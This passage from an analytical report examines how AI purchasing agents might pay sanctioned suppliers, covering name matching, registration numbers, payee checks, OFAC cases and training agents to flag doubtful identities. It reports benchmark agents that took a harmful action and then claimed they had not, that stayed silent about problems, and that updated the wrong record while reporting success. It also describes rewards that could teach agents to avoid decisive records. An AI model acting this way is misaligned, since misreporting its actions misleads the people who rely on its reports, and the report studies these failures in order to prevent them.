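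The two kinds of case account for all 26 facts that Qwen's team found, so the 85 percent figure includes no lost sanctions match. The models also completed the task, decided correctly whether to escalate and avoided a critical breach of policy in only 8 of 596 runs. GPT-4.1 mini's much lower losses suggest that better models write better summaries, and both models in the test are well behind current ones.

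In the Tarvesk case, for example, a research agent might learn that Velmar bought half of Tarvesk nine days after Zhelvano's owner was put on the sanctions list, then report only that "Tarvesk is not on the sanctions list". The report would be true, but the agent approving the payment would have no reason to ask about Velmar.

### Trusting a stored result

An agent that saves its findings can repeat an old mistake or rely on a finding that has since become wrong. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six short notes from earlier work and let them check the original records behind two of the notes before making a decision. In a purchasing version, one note warned against a cheap supplier because its deliveries were unreliable. Newer records showed that the warning had been withdrawn, but a model would learn this only if it checked that note.

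Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the outdated warning in about 75 percent of runs. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show them the current record, nearly all their decisions agreed with it. The models could act on the current record but had used their checks on other notes. In a similar business scenario with four checks instead of two, they looked up the critical note in 89 percent of runs.

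The test concerned an old prohibition, but an old clearance would be more dangerous under sanctions law. Nakayashiki's results suggest that agents might check a clearance more often than a prohibition. In the main scenario, models checked the critical note in 20 to 23 percent of runs when it contained a prohibition, and in 67 to 73 percent when it contained only favourable evidence and neutral facts. If agents treated saved clearances like the favourable notes, they would still leave about 3 in 10 unchecked. They could easily check more, because rescreening a supplier takes seconds and no company needs to limit its agent to two checks.

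An agent can also keep buying from a supplier without reviewing how earlier orders went. In one simulated year of *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 sent 17 orders to suppliers that charged for the full quantity and delivered only part of it. In its exchange with one of these suppliers, it never compared the warehouse stock with what it had ordered. Claude Opus 4.6 asked the same supplier for a quote once and never ordered. An agent that overlooks missing goods could also overlook a change in the account holder's name between invoices.

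### Why an agent may check more than a clerk

Agents also have an advantage over human staff, because they can make far more searches for the same money. In *AMLBench* (2026), which tests agents on real cases of money laundering through cryptocurrency, GPT-6 Astra made between 19 and 354 tool calls per case, with an average of about 130. No purchasing clerk would consult 130 sources before ordering $18,400 worth of seals, but an agent could try every common spelling of a supplier's name, search company registers in several countries and screen each director it finds, all in the supplier's own language.

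Human checks are also less reliable than they may seem. *Copyright-Bench* found that people who were not reminded about copyright chose protected pictures in about 36 percent of cases, almost as often as the best models. But a reminder helped people more than it helped the models, cutting the human rate to between 0 and 7 percent, below that of any model. The FCA found that trained analysts at one bank also skipped steps.

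More searching brings up more namesakes, and an agent that consults 130 sources could mistake another company's record for the supplier's at each one. It would need to keep track of which company each record describes. The pump maker's agent had the web access and the time for such a search but was not instructed to do one.

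## Checks that hold an action until identity is settled

A company can build checks into its purchasing and payment software that block an action until the agent supplies certain evidence. Stopping a doubtful payment then does not depend on the agent's judgement. Such checks could have stopped the order from Jelvano at several points, the first before the agent searched the sanctions list.

### Numbers in place of names

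A company's registration number stays the same however the company spells its name, and Zhelvano's list entry includes one. If the pump maker's software had required a registration number for each new supplier, the agent would have had to ask Jelvano for it, and searching for that number would have found the entry. The number would also distinguish Zhelvano from Zelvano Idraulica of Brescia, which has its own number in the Italian register.

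Ordinary software can compare registration numbers, but it must also compare the countries, because two registers may issue the same number. A supplier could mistype its number or give another company's, so the agent needs to look up the number in the official register and compare that record with the invoice. These checks require a message to the supplier and perhaps cause a day's delay.

A matching identification number is strong evidence that two records describe the same company. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that they describe different companies, because many list entries have no number, so the agent still has to search for the name.

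The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one organisation worldwide. The last two characters are check digits calculated from the others, so software can detect most typing errors. The foundation that runs the system publishes the records free of charge, including each company's parent if the company has reported one. A parent is defined as a company that includes the other in its consolidated accounts, so the records would not show a person on a sanctions list who personally owns half of a supplier.

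The LEI's main limitation is that only a few million organisations have one, and most of them got it because financial regulators require it for trading in securities and derivatives. Holders must also renew it every year, and many let it lapse. A small maker of shaft seals may never have needed an LEI, so a company that insisted on one would turn away many innocent suppliers. The company could instead use the LEI when a supplier has one and the registration number when it doesn't.

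### Checking the name on the account

Banks in several countries now compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account. Britain's version is Confirmation of Payee. The payments regulator fined Bank of Ireland UK £3.7 million for introducing it 14 months late, which left £6.9 billion in payments unprotected, according to Credit Connect's *Bank of Ireland fined £3.7m after missing Confirmation of Payee safeguard deadline* (2026). The EU's version, Verification of Payee, started on 5 October 2025, and 2,785 banks and other payment firms had joined by early November, according to *EPC's Verification of Payee scheme* (2025) on the trade site nocash.ro.

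*Safer euro payments* (2026), a notice from the Polish bank PKO BP, lists the three main results the payee's bank can report after checking the payee's name: a match, no match or a close match. A close match covers minor differences in punctuation, word order or legal form, such as "GmbH", and the payer also receives the account holder's full name. The payer then decides whether to send the money.

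If Jelvano's invoice lists an account that a European bank holds in the name of Zhelvano Gidravlika, the check would probably return "no match", and the company's software could hold the payment until the supplier explained the difference. After a close match, the software should screen the name the bank returns. An agent trying to complete the order might instead copy that name into the payment and try again. The second check would then report a match without anyone having asked why the supplier uses two names.

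Payee checks don't cover every payment. EU law lets businesses opt out when they submit many payments as one batch, as a company might to pay a month's invoices. Cross-border checks still depend on systems built country by country, according to PYMNTS's *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026), and the US Federal Reserve introduced a name-checking tool for financial institutions only in January 2026. The pump maker might therefore be unable to check the name on a foreign account.

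Even a perfect match confirms only who holds the account. If Jelvano had opened its account as Jelvano Hydraulics, the bank would have reported a match for a listed company. Tarvesk, the reseller with the listed owner, could supply a valid registration number, an LEI and an account in its own name, and US law would still block it. The pump maker's software should therefore record who the supplier is separately from whether the law allows the pump maker to deal with it.

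### Screening before the company commits itself

Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015* (2026) describes how Pegasus, a small Californian freight forwarder, had the identifiers it needed but did not search for them. On 30 May 2023 OFAC listed Youli, a Chinese supplier of pill presses, along with its phone number and email address. That August, a US maker of nutritional supplements hired Pegasus to arrange the purchase and shipment of a $5,950 sugar-packet filling machine from Youli.

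On 12 September, Pegasus sent Youli shipping instructions at the listed email address. Pegasus did not screen the supplier until just before the machine left China. By then Youli had changed its name, and the shipping documents showed the new name with the old phone number. An employee searched for the new name and found nothing. Company policy also required a search for the phone number and email address, either of which would have matched.

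Earlier screening would probably have been easier too. Pegasus had helped the same customer import another machine from Youli, so it had reason to know the supplier by its listed name. If a company policy lists the details to check but not when to check them, an agent, like an employee, can put off the search until the deal is nearly complete.

Pegasus had another chance to catch the problem after its first search, when US customs detained the machine on 3 November and sent Pegasus a notice that named OFAC. About a week later, Pegasus paid $1,463.55 in import duties and fees on the machine. An agent that handles customs bills could make the same mistake if the notice went to an inbox it doesn't check. The company's software could prevent this by suspending all payments related to a shipment as soon as an official notice about it arrives.

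Pegasus settled for about 85 percent of the base penalty. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) lists four apparent violations for dealing in blocked property and six for failing to answer a subpoena fully, so the settlement covers more than the screening error.

Urgency makes late screening more dangerous. In May 2022, a manufacturer urgently needed car parts moved from Mexico to Argentina. The freight forwarder Fracht could not find an aircraft, turned to a broker, and hired a carrier without following its own compliance procedures, according to OFAC. If the pump maker's agent screens only at payment, it will already have placed an order and may be close to its deadline.

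The software could instead require a completed search before the agent sends any supplier a purchase order or a controlled technical drawing. The agent would have to screen only the firms it is about to deal with, not every firm it finds on the web. The search takes seconds, though a person may need much longer to review any alert. In a case that ended in an $11.8 million penalty, OFAC advised companies with real-time automated systems to match their controls to "the size, speed, and complexity" of the business, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$11.8 million penalty for years-long sanctions violations*.

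### Requiring exactly one matching record

When the agent is ready to act, it still has to apply the result to the right supplier. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) propose controlling this step with typed action contracts, which are software specifications, not legal agreements. Each contract covers one action, such as updating a client's record, and defines the fields the model must fill in, the kind of data each field accepts and who may perform the action.

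The model can only propose an action. The company's software then checks the user's permission, looks for missing fields and tests the data against the company's rules before making the change. If the model supplies a name, the software searches for it and proceeds only when exactly one record matches. If a user asks to "update John's phone number" and the file has three Johns, the software returns all three and changes nothing until the user picks one.

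Sohail and Haider tested the design on a business system for managing clients, using GPT-4o mini. They ran 25 scenarios once with the protections and once with most of them switched off:

| | With the protections | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks completed** | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| **Changes to the wrong record** | 0 | 2 |
| **Ambiguous names that led to a question** | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Tasks in which a person intervened** | 8 | 0 |
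| **Average time for a routine action** | 6.0 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

The system's ordinary permission checks could not catch the two wrong changes because the user was allowed to make them and the data was valid. In one case, the model updated the wrong John and reported success. The protections also helped the model finish its work, because it could ask for missing fields when an error message named them.

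The test was very small, with only four scenarios involving ambiguous names. The researchers switched off three protections together, including a step in which a person confirms certain tasks, so the result does not show how much the one-record rule contributed. The test did not include making payments or screening suppliers. Contracts also need to be written carefully. One that lacked default values for some fields caused five failed attempts in a row before the researchers corrected it.

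A payment contract for the pump maker could require a supplier record, a registration number, a checked bank account and the date of a completed sanctions search. The registration number matters because a name search, like Suresh Babu and Indukuri's gate, can select Zelvano Idraulica when Jelvano is not in the supplier file. A search for Jelvano's registration number would find no match, so the agent would have to set up a new supplier and complete the identity checks.

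A company can also remove listed parties from the options its software offers. Bank of America's payment system chose intermediary banks from a vendor's directory that included blocked banks. In January 2023 the bank began removing the blocked banks automatically, according to Mr. Sanctions. But employees and customers could still enter a bank by hand, and payments through blocked banks continued until March 2025. Likewise, an approved supplier file would protect the pump maker only if the agent could not enter an account that wasn't in the file.

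### Dividing a possible match between rules and a model

A search alert does not establish that the customer and the listed party are the same. Huyut proposes that ordinary software handle dates and a language model handle names. The model could clear an alert on the name alone only if it was confident and the customer's name was not close to another spelling of the listed name. A consistency check would compare each decision with the model's stated assessment.

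The combination is untested, but the study's breakdown of its errors allows a rough estimate of what each part might catch:

| | Listed people wrongly cleared | Declared a date conflict | Contradicted its own assessment | Declared a different name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 21 | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| **Qwen3.8-Flash-Next** | 24 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 17 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
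| **Possible remedy** | | Date rule | Consistency check | Human review |

The date rule and the consistency check together might have prevented 47 of the 62 errors. Qwen's errors would have fallen from 24 to 1, but Gemma's only from 17 to 11, because most of Gemma's errors were consistent and concerned names. These figures are optimistic, because a model that wrongly saw a date conflict might also have misjudged the name, and new instructions could produce new mistakes.

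The consistency check is very easy to implement. If the model's output classifies a name as a variant and the dates are compatible, the software escalates the alert regardless of the model's verdict. The date rule needs more careful writing because it must allow for small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, without treating every conflict as a typing error.

Companies have no birth dates, so the pump maker's software would compare registration numbers. If the supplier's number matches a list entry, the software should hold the order. A different number suggests another company, but the software should clear an alert on that basis only if both numbers come from the same register and the agent has confirmed the supplier's. The Brescia firm would fail that test, because its number is Italian and Zhelvano's is not. A rule strict enough to stop Jelvano would also prevent the model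 from clearing the Brescia firm alone, because the firm's name is so close to the listed one. A person would have to check its address, owners and history.

### Human review of alerts

Companies ask people to review the alerts that a model escalates. Huyut argues that reviewers should also check a sample of the alerts it clears, because the serious errors are among those and a reviewer who sees only escalated alerts will never find them. Reviewing this sample would also restore some human judgement to decisions that might fall under Article 76(5).

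A small random sample would find few of the errors. Gemma cleared about 1,660 customers in the main test, including the 17 listed people. A reviewer who checked one in ten would see about two of the 17 on average, and far fewer in a real bank, where listed customers are much rarer. The bank might also have opened the accounts by then. Sampling can reveal a pattern, such as a model that rejects reordered names, but it does not hold individual payments. Huyut also suggests a stricter policy of escalating every doubt about a name, which would catch more errors but take up some of the time the model had saved.

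That time can be considerable. Without first-level review, Huyut's fuzzy search would have sent 135.5 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator. If each review took 12 minutes, as it took human experts in He and colleagues' study, those reviews would take 27 hours. The date rule would reduce this to about five hours, and Gemma to about seven minutes. Huyut designed many of the customers to resemble listed people, so an ordinary bank would have fewer alerts per customer, but it would have many more customers.

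A reviewer who has cleared hundreds of false alerts may come to expect the next one to be false too. Enforcement cases are consistent with this, but we can't use them to measure the effect. For example, Bank of America analysts cleared true matches, but Mr. Sanctions does not report how many alerts they judged correctly, so we can't calculate their error rate.

A company can measure its own reviewers by planting true matches among their alerts, much as the FCA plants altered names in banks' software. If reviewers clear 6 of 60 planted matches, their miss rate is about 10 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent. The company must make sure that nobody acts on the planted alerts, and reviewing them takes some of the reviewers' time.

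Staff can also release a hold because they misunderstand it. In April 2025 Bank of America restricted two business accounts after OFAC listed a person authorised to sign for them. The owner, that person's adult child, asked to close the accounts and move the money to an unrestricted one. Anti-money-laundering staff approved the request, and a branch transferred $189,869. The bank's sanctions team noticed before the owner could use the money and blocked the new accounts. It would have been safer if the software had let only the sanctions team release the funds.

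At the pump maker, the production manager is a poor choice of reviewer because the manager needs the seals and may know nothing about Russian spelling. A reviewer also can't discover the error from an approval request that contains only "Pay Jelvano Hydraulics $18,400". The request should go to someone who is not responsible for the delivery date, and it should show the closest list entry, the details that agree or conflict, and those still missing.

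### Screening again when the list changes

A supplier that was lawful to deal with when the agent placed an order may be on a list when the invoice arrives. The company therefore needs to compare new list entries with its saved suppliers and open orders, and to check the payee again just before payment. Software can limit the work by checking only what has changed since the last update.

Screening can miss a new sanctions listing if the software's copy of the list is out of date. Global Relay's *OFAC settles with SkyGeek Logistics for alleged Russian sanctions violations* reports that SkyGeek, an aviation supplier, screened orders for a company called Flavic on the day OFAC listed it, but the software did not yet include the listing. Bank of America's failed update of 7 February 2025 was not fully active until 12 February. Payment software could hold payments when its copy of the list is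 older than the latest official version. If the download failed, every payment would wait, so the company would need staff who could search the official list directly.

Under EU law, instant euro transfers must arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for an analyst to investigate an alert. Since January 2025, banks that offer these transfers have instead had to check their own customers against EU asset-freeze lists at least once a day and immediately after any change to the lists. They may not also screen the payer and payee against those lists during each transfer. They may still run checks required by other sanctions, such as those of the United States.

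This arrangement removes a source of false alerts and delays, but it makes the payer more dependent on the payee's bank. Suppose a German manufacturer's agent sends an instant payment to a supplier on the EU list. The manufacturer's bank has checked the manufacturer, and the supplier's bank must check the supplier. If the supplier's bank has missed the listing because of a variant spelling, the transfer goes through. The manufacturer still has its own duty not to pay a listed party, so its software has to hold the payment before the agent sends it, because the supplier will have the money ten seconds later.

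## Training agents to recognise and flag uncertain identity

Payment software is unlikely to detect a warning sign that its rules don't cover, such as an invoice that names a bank in a sanctioned manufacturer's home city. A language model can detect such signs, and developers could train an agent to respond by checking further or holding the payment.

No published study appears to have trained an agent to recognise and flag uncertain identity. The related work Huyut reviewed in November 2026 includes systems that match names, process identity documents and sort alerts, but no agent that learns to pause its own payment when it doubts who the payee is. The evidence therefore comes from training on related skills, such as asking questions and matching names.

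### Three things an agent can do

Before it pays a supplier, a well-trained agent would choose among three actions:

- **Act**, if the evidence identifies the supplier and rules out the listed parties it resembles.
- **Look for more evidence**, if a search or a question could settle the doubt.
- **Flag**, if the doubt remains or the evidence points to a listed party. The agent holds the payment and tells a person which list entries the supplier might match and why.

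In a good flag on Jelvano, the agent would name Zhelvano Gidravlika as the possible match and explain that both names could come from the same Russian name. It would add that a registration number would settle the question, but that the supplier has not given one.

### When a flag is worth its cost

Suppose *p* is the probability that the supplier is a listed party, *C* is the cost of a breach and *R* is the cost of a review. Paying without a review has an expected cost of *p* × *C*. The agent should therefore flag the supplier when:

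*p* × *C* > *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / *C*

If a breach costs $400,000, slightly more than the US statutory maximum for one small payment, and a review costs $50, the threshold for review is a 50 / 400,000 chance that the supplier is listed. That is 0.0125 percent, or 1 in 8,000. An agent that is 98 percent sure a supplier is not listed puts the chance that it is listed at 2 percent. Paying without a review would then have an expected cost of $8,000, or 160 times the cost of the review. Even if a breach cost only $25,000, the threshold would be 0.2 percent, still well below the agent's 2 percent.

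The bank customer from the earlier matching example shows how the threshold works in practice. The bank began with odds of 1 in 100,000 that the customer was a particular listed person:

| Evidence | Probability of a match | Expected cost of going ahead | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name agrees** | 0.94% | $3,800 | Look for more evidence |
| **Name agrees, birth date conflicts** | 0.095% | $380 | Look for more evidence |
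| **Name agrees, identity number conflicts** | 0.0095% | $38 | Act |
| **Name and birth date agree** | 99.4% | $398,000 | Flag |

An agent that can look up a person's identity number should do so before it asks a reviewer, because a conflicting number brings the risk below the threshold. A conflicting birth date is not enough, because clerks make mistakes with dates.

The formula leaves out the harm a flag can do to an innocent party. If the delay costs that party $200, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,600. The formula also leaves out the matches that reviewers miss. They miss more when they have too many alerts, so each extra flag can make the others less reliable.

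The formula also treats a breach as acceptable if its expected cost is low enough. If only 1 supplier in 10,000 were listed, a company following the formula would pay every new supplier without a review, but sanctions law has no exception for breaches with a low expected cost. For the same reason, a company should not reduce *C* to reflect the chance that the authorities never find out.

No current model can reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 8,000 from one of 1 in 800. Models' match scores bunch near 0 and 100, and testing such a small probability takes a lot of data. If a model cleared 24,000 suppliers and none was listed, that would be barely enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate was below 1 in 8,000. A company would do better to turn the threshold into a rule, such as flagging any supplier whose name is close to a listed one unless a verified identifier rules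 out the match.

### How often agents hold back when they should

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. It uses 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in 42 simulated work environments. One task in each pair contains a problem that should make the agent refuse or ask a question, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting records. An agent passes only if it carries out the sound task and holds back on the flawed one. Always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25 percent.

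The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent. On average, the models handled 81 percent of the sound tasks correctly but only 59 percent of the flawed ones.

Models scored lowest on pairs with conflicting evidence, averaging 28 percent, and no model exceeded 40 percent. In one task, a file's own data gave its version as 2024, while the official registry gave 2025. A purchasing agent faces a similar problem when an invoice conflicts with a company register. Among tasks where a problem appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output, so better searching would not have prevented them.

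More capable models did not reliably show more restraint. A model that completed the sound task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the flawed one. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more often than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks and held back less often, so developers probably need to train restraint directly.

In 18 percent of the flawed tasks, the agent took no harmful action but did not say anything was wrong. If a purchasing agent did this with Jelvano, the production manager might assume the software had failed and place the order by hand. In another 3 percent, the agent took the harmful action and then claimed it had not. A flag sent after the payment would not prevent the breach.

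Language models generated the tasks, none of which involved sanctions. Half of the tasks were flawed, a far higher share than a purchasing agent would meet, and developers have since released stronger models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how a current purchasing agent would perform, but they show that the ability to finish a task and the ability to stop can develop separately.

### Training models to ask

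Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, studied agents that can ask a person for help. They created three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks by removing facts, making them vague or adding contradictions. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39 percent when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell from 86 to 5 percent.

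The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good actions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found.

The trained model asked better questions and solved more unseen tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, though by less. But each subject had only 30 test tasks. Both subjects also used the same question tool and the same kinds of planted gaps, so the model may partly have learned to recognise this type of test.

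Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained Qwen2.5-7B mainly on mathematical and medical questions with missing details. Its accuracy on similar test questions from four benchmarks rose from 33 to 62 percent, and the share of cases in which it obtained every missing detail before answering rose from 21 to 68 percent. On a separate mathematics benchmark, its accuracy rose from 32 to 54 percent.

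The training also made the model ask when it did not need to. The original model answered all of a benchmark's clear tasks directly, but the trained model answered only 62.5 percent of them directly, and a version trained to correct users' false claims answered 50 percent. All these scores are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that there were as few as eight clear tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A drop is unsurprising, though, because the reward took away two points whenever the model answered before its last turn. Zhao and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate example dialogues, which improved its questions but worsened its performance outside the training subjects.

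Other projects focus on the quality of the question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. If a developer applied this to Jelvano, asking for the registration number might raise the probability of a correct verdict from 50 to 95 percent and earn a large reward. Asking whether the company is sanctioned might earn nothing, because a company would probably say no whether or not it was sanctioned.

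*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a model to ask a follow-up question when a tool call fails because information is missing, and examines how well the method generalises across agents. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains a model to separate its private reasoning from its questions to the user, and reports that more tasks succeed, in shorter conversations. Both methods mainly address incomplete requests. The production manager's request for seals was clear and the doubt was about the supplier, so it is uncertain whether these gains would extend to identity checks.

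### Training models to state honest probabilities

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If it gives each of a group of suppliers a 10 percent chance of being listed, about one in ten of them should be listed. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier research found that prompting alone is not enough and that developers often have to train models to abstain. That research mostly scored single answers to questions, so it does not show whether such training would help an agent that must search several records before it can judge its uncertainty.

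Developers can train an agent's calibration with a scoring rule that gives the best average score when the agent reports its actual estimate of the probability. One such rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability that the supplier is listed and the outcome, counted as 1 if it is listed and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better.

The Brier score does little to train a model to estimate very small probabilities accurately. Suppose a supplier has a 1 percent chance of being listed, but the model estimates 0.01 percent. This error moves the supplier from 80 times the flagging threshold to just below it, yet adds only about 0.0001 to the average score. A logarithmic score would penalise the error more. If the supplier turned out to be listed, the penalty would be 9.2 for an estimate of 0.01 percent and 4.6 for an estimate of 1 percent.

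### Training on names and screening decisions

Two published systems come closer to sanctions work. Chourasia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform that verifies its users' identities. They first trained the model on about 10,000 names to split a name into its parts, then on 20,000 labelled pairs to match names. They expanded the pairs to more than 50,000 by swapping the two names, reordering their parts and deleting spaces.

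On 50,000 real pairs, the model reached an F1 of 99.4 percent, compared with 97.3 percent when it was not taught name structure and 91.1 percent for GPT-4o given a few examples. None of the test names had appeared in training, so the gain held for new names. But all the test pairs came from one platform's records, and the researchers did not test the model on a sanctions list.

The model can only answer yes or no, so it cannot flag a doubtful pair. It also sees only names, so it could not distinguish the two men called Khalid Mehmood. Dream11 could rely on the model's accuracy to end manual review, saving more than $500,000 a year, because a genuine user whom the model rejects can contact customer service. But the model missed about 11 of every 1,000 true matches, and a listed party that a sanctions screening system misses has no reason to complain.

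ARIA, the agent that He and colleagues built for TikTok Pay, learns without changing the underlying model. It stores each expert reply as a dated note and compares new notes with old ones. If a new note contradicts an old one, ARIA marks the old note as replaced or possibly outdated, and can ask an expert to resolve the conflict. This suits sanctions rules, which change often. However, ARIA gives less weight to notes that nobody has confirmed recently, so it could neglect an old rule that still applies.

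He and colleagues also fine-tuned a model in advance, which allows a direct comparison. All three versions in this table used Qwen2.5-7B:

| | True matches found, out of 156 | Other cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **No special training** | 101 (65%) | 61% |
| **Fine-tuned before use** | 109 (70%) | 68% |
| **ARIA, with up to 1,000 questions to experts** | 131 (84%) | 78% |

The researchers gave the fine-tuned model data equivalent to 1,000 expert answers. ARIA's advantage seems to come partly from experts' explanations. With 100 questions, the GPT-4o version found 130 matches when experts could explain their decisions and 124 when they gave only the verdict.

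Most of the improvement came from having access to experts, and less from ARIA's skill at choosing when to ask them. GPT-4o found 110 matches without help. With 1,000 questions, the GPT-4o version of ARIA found 139, while an agent that asked about randomly chosen cases found 134. An agent trained to recognise its own doubts would need to beat random questioning by a wider margin to justify much expense.

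In another test by He and colleagues, ARIA had to identify types of clause in contracts. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 64 percent after it received up to 2,000 answers from a language model acting as the expert. The method therefore worked on a second task, but ARIA learned that task from new guidance, so the result does not show that lessons from name screening transfer to other tasks.

### Building training cases from public lists

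Developers could build much of the training data from public records. Smith and colleagues released 755,540 pairs of records. OpenSanctions analysts judged about 501,000 of them, marking roughly 328,000 as the same party and 173,000 as different. Developers should leave out the other third, which are automatically merged records of relationships. These are all matches, so a model could learn to label pairs "same" from the type of record alone. The licence forbids commercial use, so a company would need to get separate permission or build its own data from official lists.

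The analysts' pairs include real spelling variants, real namesakes and many records with missing fields. In 12,453 of the true matches, the two records name entirely different countries, which could teach a model not to clear someone just because the nationalities differ. The collection lacks pairs that OpenSanctions' candidate search missed. Developers could fill that gap by pairing an official name with a very different alias from the same list entry. Huyut has published code that generates Turkish spellings, swapped dates and invented namesakes.

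An agent also has to learn whether the available evidence can settle a case. Suppose a bank customer called Khalid Mehmood resembles a list entry that includes an identity number. Developers could turn this into four training cases by changing only what the agent can learn about the customer's number:

| Customer's identity number | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| **In the file, and different from the listed one** | Clear the alert |
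| **In the file, and the same as the listed one** | Flag a likely match |
| **Missing from the file, but in a document the agent can open** | Open the document, then decide |
| **Unavailable, with no other detail to separate the two men** | Flag, and name the missing number |

In the last case, flagging is correct even if the developer knows the invented customer is innocent. If the reward depended on that hidden fact, the agent would sometimes earn points for a lucky guess. Developers could create similar cases for companies by placing a listed owner in a second register or by removing the page that names the owner.

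The agent would learn bad habits from mistakes in the training data. Developers could check their training cases with a simple date rule, like the one that exposed the faulty birth dates in Huyut's test, and investigate every disagreement before training begins.

### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

A poorly designed reward could teach an agent to guess. Suppose the agent earns one point for completing a lawful order, loses one for paying a listed party and gets nothing for flagging uncertainty. If *p* is the probability that the supplier is listed, paying earns (1 − *p*) − *p* points on average. This is positive whenever *p* is below 50 percent, so the agent would learn to pay a supplier it thought had a 40 percent chance of being listed.

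Realistic penalties can instead lead an agent to flag too many suppliers. If the penalty is 400,000 points for a breach and 50 for a flag, one wrong payment cancels the points saved by correctly clearing 8,000 suppliers. An agent that makes many mistakes early in training would do best by flagging everyone, and might then never learn to tell suppliers apart.

The reward that Trinh and colleagues used allows some unnecessary questions. An agent that asks two useless questions for every useful one still gains 0.1 points, plus the bonus for finding a gap. That may be acceptable in software work, but a purchasing agent that did this would hold up many lawful orders.

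A better reward would score the solvable and unsolvable cases separately, so the agent could not do well by treating every case alike. It would give full credit for a flag only if the agent named the right list entry and the missing detail. The agent would lose points for flagging a supplier when one more search would have cleared it. It would also lose points for paying before it opened the decisive record, even if the supplier turned out to be innocent, because otherwise it could learn to avoid records that might stop an order.

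### Objections to training agents to flag

One objection is that flags would burden people with common or transliterated names most. If 1 person in 200 shares a listed person's name, a bank with 100,000 customers has about 500 namesakes. In the earlier example, a customer with such a common name and a conflicting birth date would still have a 0.019 percent chance of being the listed person, just above the threshold. Careless reports of name matches can do harm, as when one stopped Sergio Ramirez from buying a car in his own name.

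Training could reduce this burden by teaching agents to look for another identifier before flagging, and to report doubts only to colleagues. People with few official documents would still wait longer. Developers should count needless flags separately for different languages and naming traditions, because a low average could hide a high rate in one group.

Models may also learn the format of the training cases instead of the skill. Chourasia and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. Their model memorised surface patterns before they added altered copies of the names, after which its F1 score rose from 94.6 to 97.3 percent. A purchasing agent might learn to treat a Russian name beside an open company register as a sign of a test, then fail to check a supplier named in an ordinary email. More varied training would help, but developers can only tell whether it worked by testing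 the agent on scripts, registers and tools it has not seen.

Checks outside the agent seem better than training for catching missing fields and making exact comparisons. A rule in payment software that requires a registration number works however the agent was trained, and a company can inspect it. However, outside checks can also stop agents unnecessarily. The entity-binding gate that Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested prevented every wrong-entity action, but it also held many tasks that the models could have completed correctly.

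Outside checks also depend on the facts they receive. If a research agent does not pass on the name of Tarvesk's part-owner, Velmar, the payment software cannot screen Velmar. A trained agent could supply more of these facts and clear more innocent suppliers before a person has to review them. Nobody has measured whether these benefits would justify the cost of the training.

### An evaluation that would settle the question

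Researchers could compare an ordinary agent with a trained one on the same simulated orders, testing each agent with and without outside checks. All four arrangements would use the same underlying model, search tools and sanctions lists. The simulated orders should resemble the production manager's order for seals and give no hint that sanctions matter.

The test might include 3,000 listed or blocked suppliers among 60,000 lawful ones, so agents could not assume every order contained a problem. The unlawful cases would cover variant names, misleading records of innocent namesakes, and hidden owners. Many of the lawful suppliers would have names close to listed ones. Half the cases would use scripts, registers and tools absent from training.

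The researchers would measure:

- **Breaches**, including any payment that the agent flagged only afterwards.
- **Useful flags**, which name the right candidate and the evidence still missing.
- **Needless flags**, counted for every 1,000 lawful orders and separately for each group of names.
- **Review time**, including the time people spend on questions from the agent.

With 3,000 unlawful cases, the test could detect fairly small differences. If the ordinary agent paid 60 of these suppliers and the trained agent paid 30, both with the same outside checks, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The same rates in only 300 cases would mean 6 payments against 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

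The researchers should publish the pass mark before they begin. A reasonable standard would be for training to at least halve the breaches that still occur with outside checks in place, without increasing needless flags for any group of names. The agent would have to meet this standard on the unfamiliar cases, because if it improved only on the familiar ones, it would probably have learned the format of the training. If the trained agent did no better than an ordinary agent with the same checks, companies should spend the money on broader name searches and better ownership data instead.
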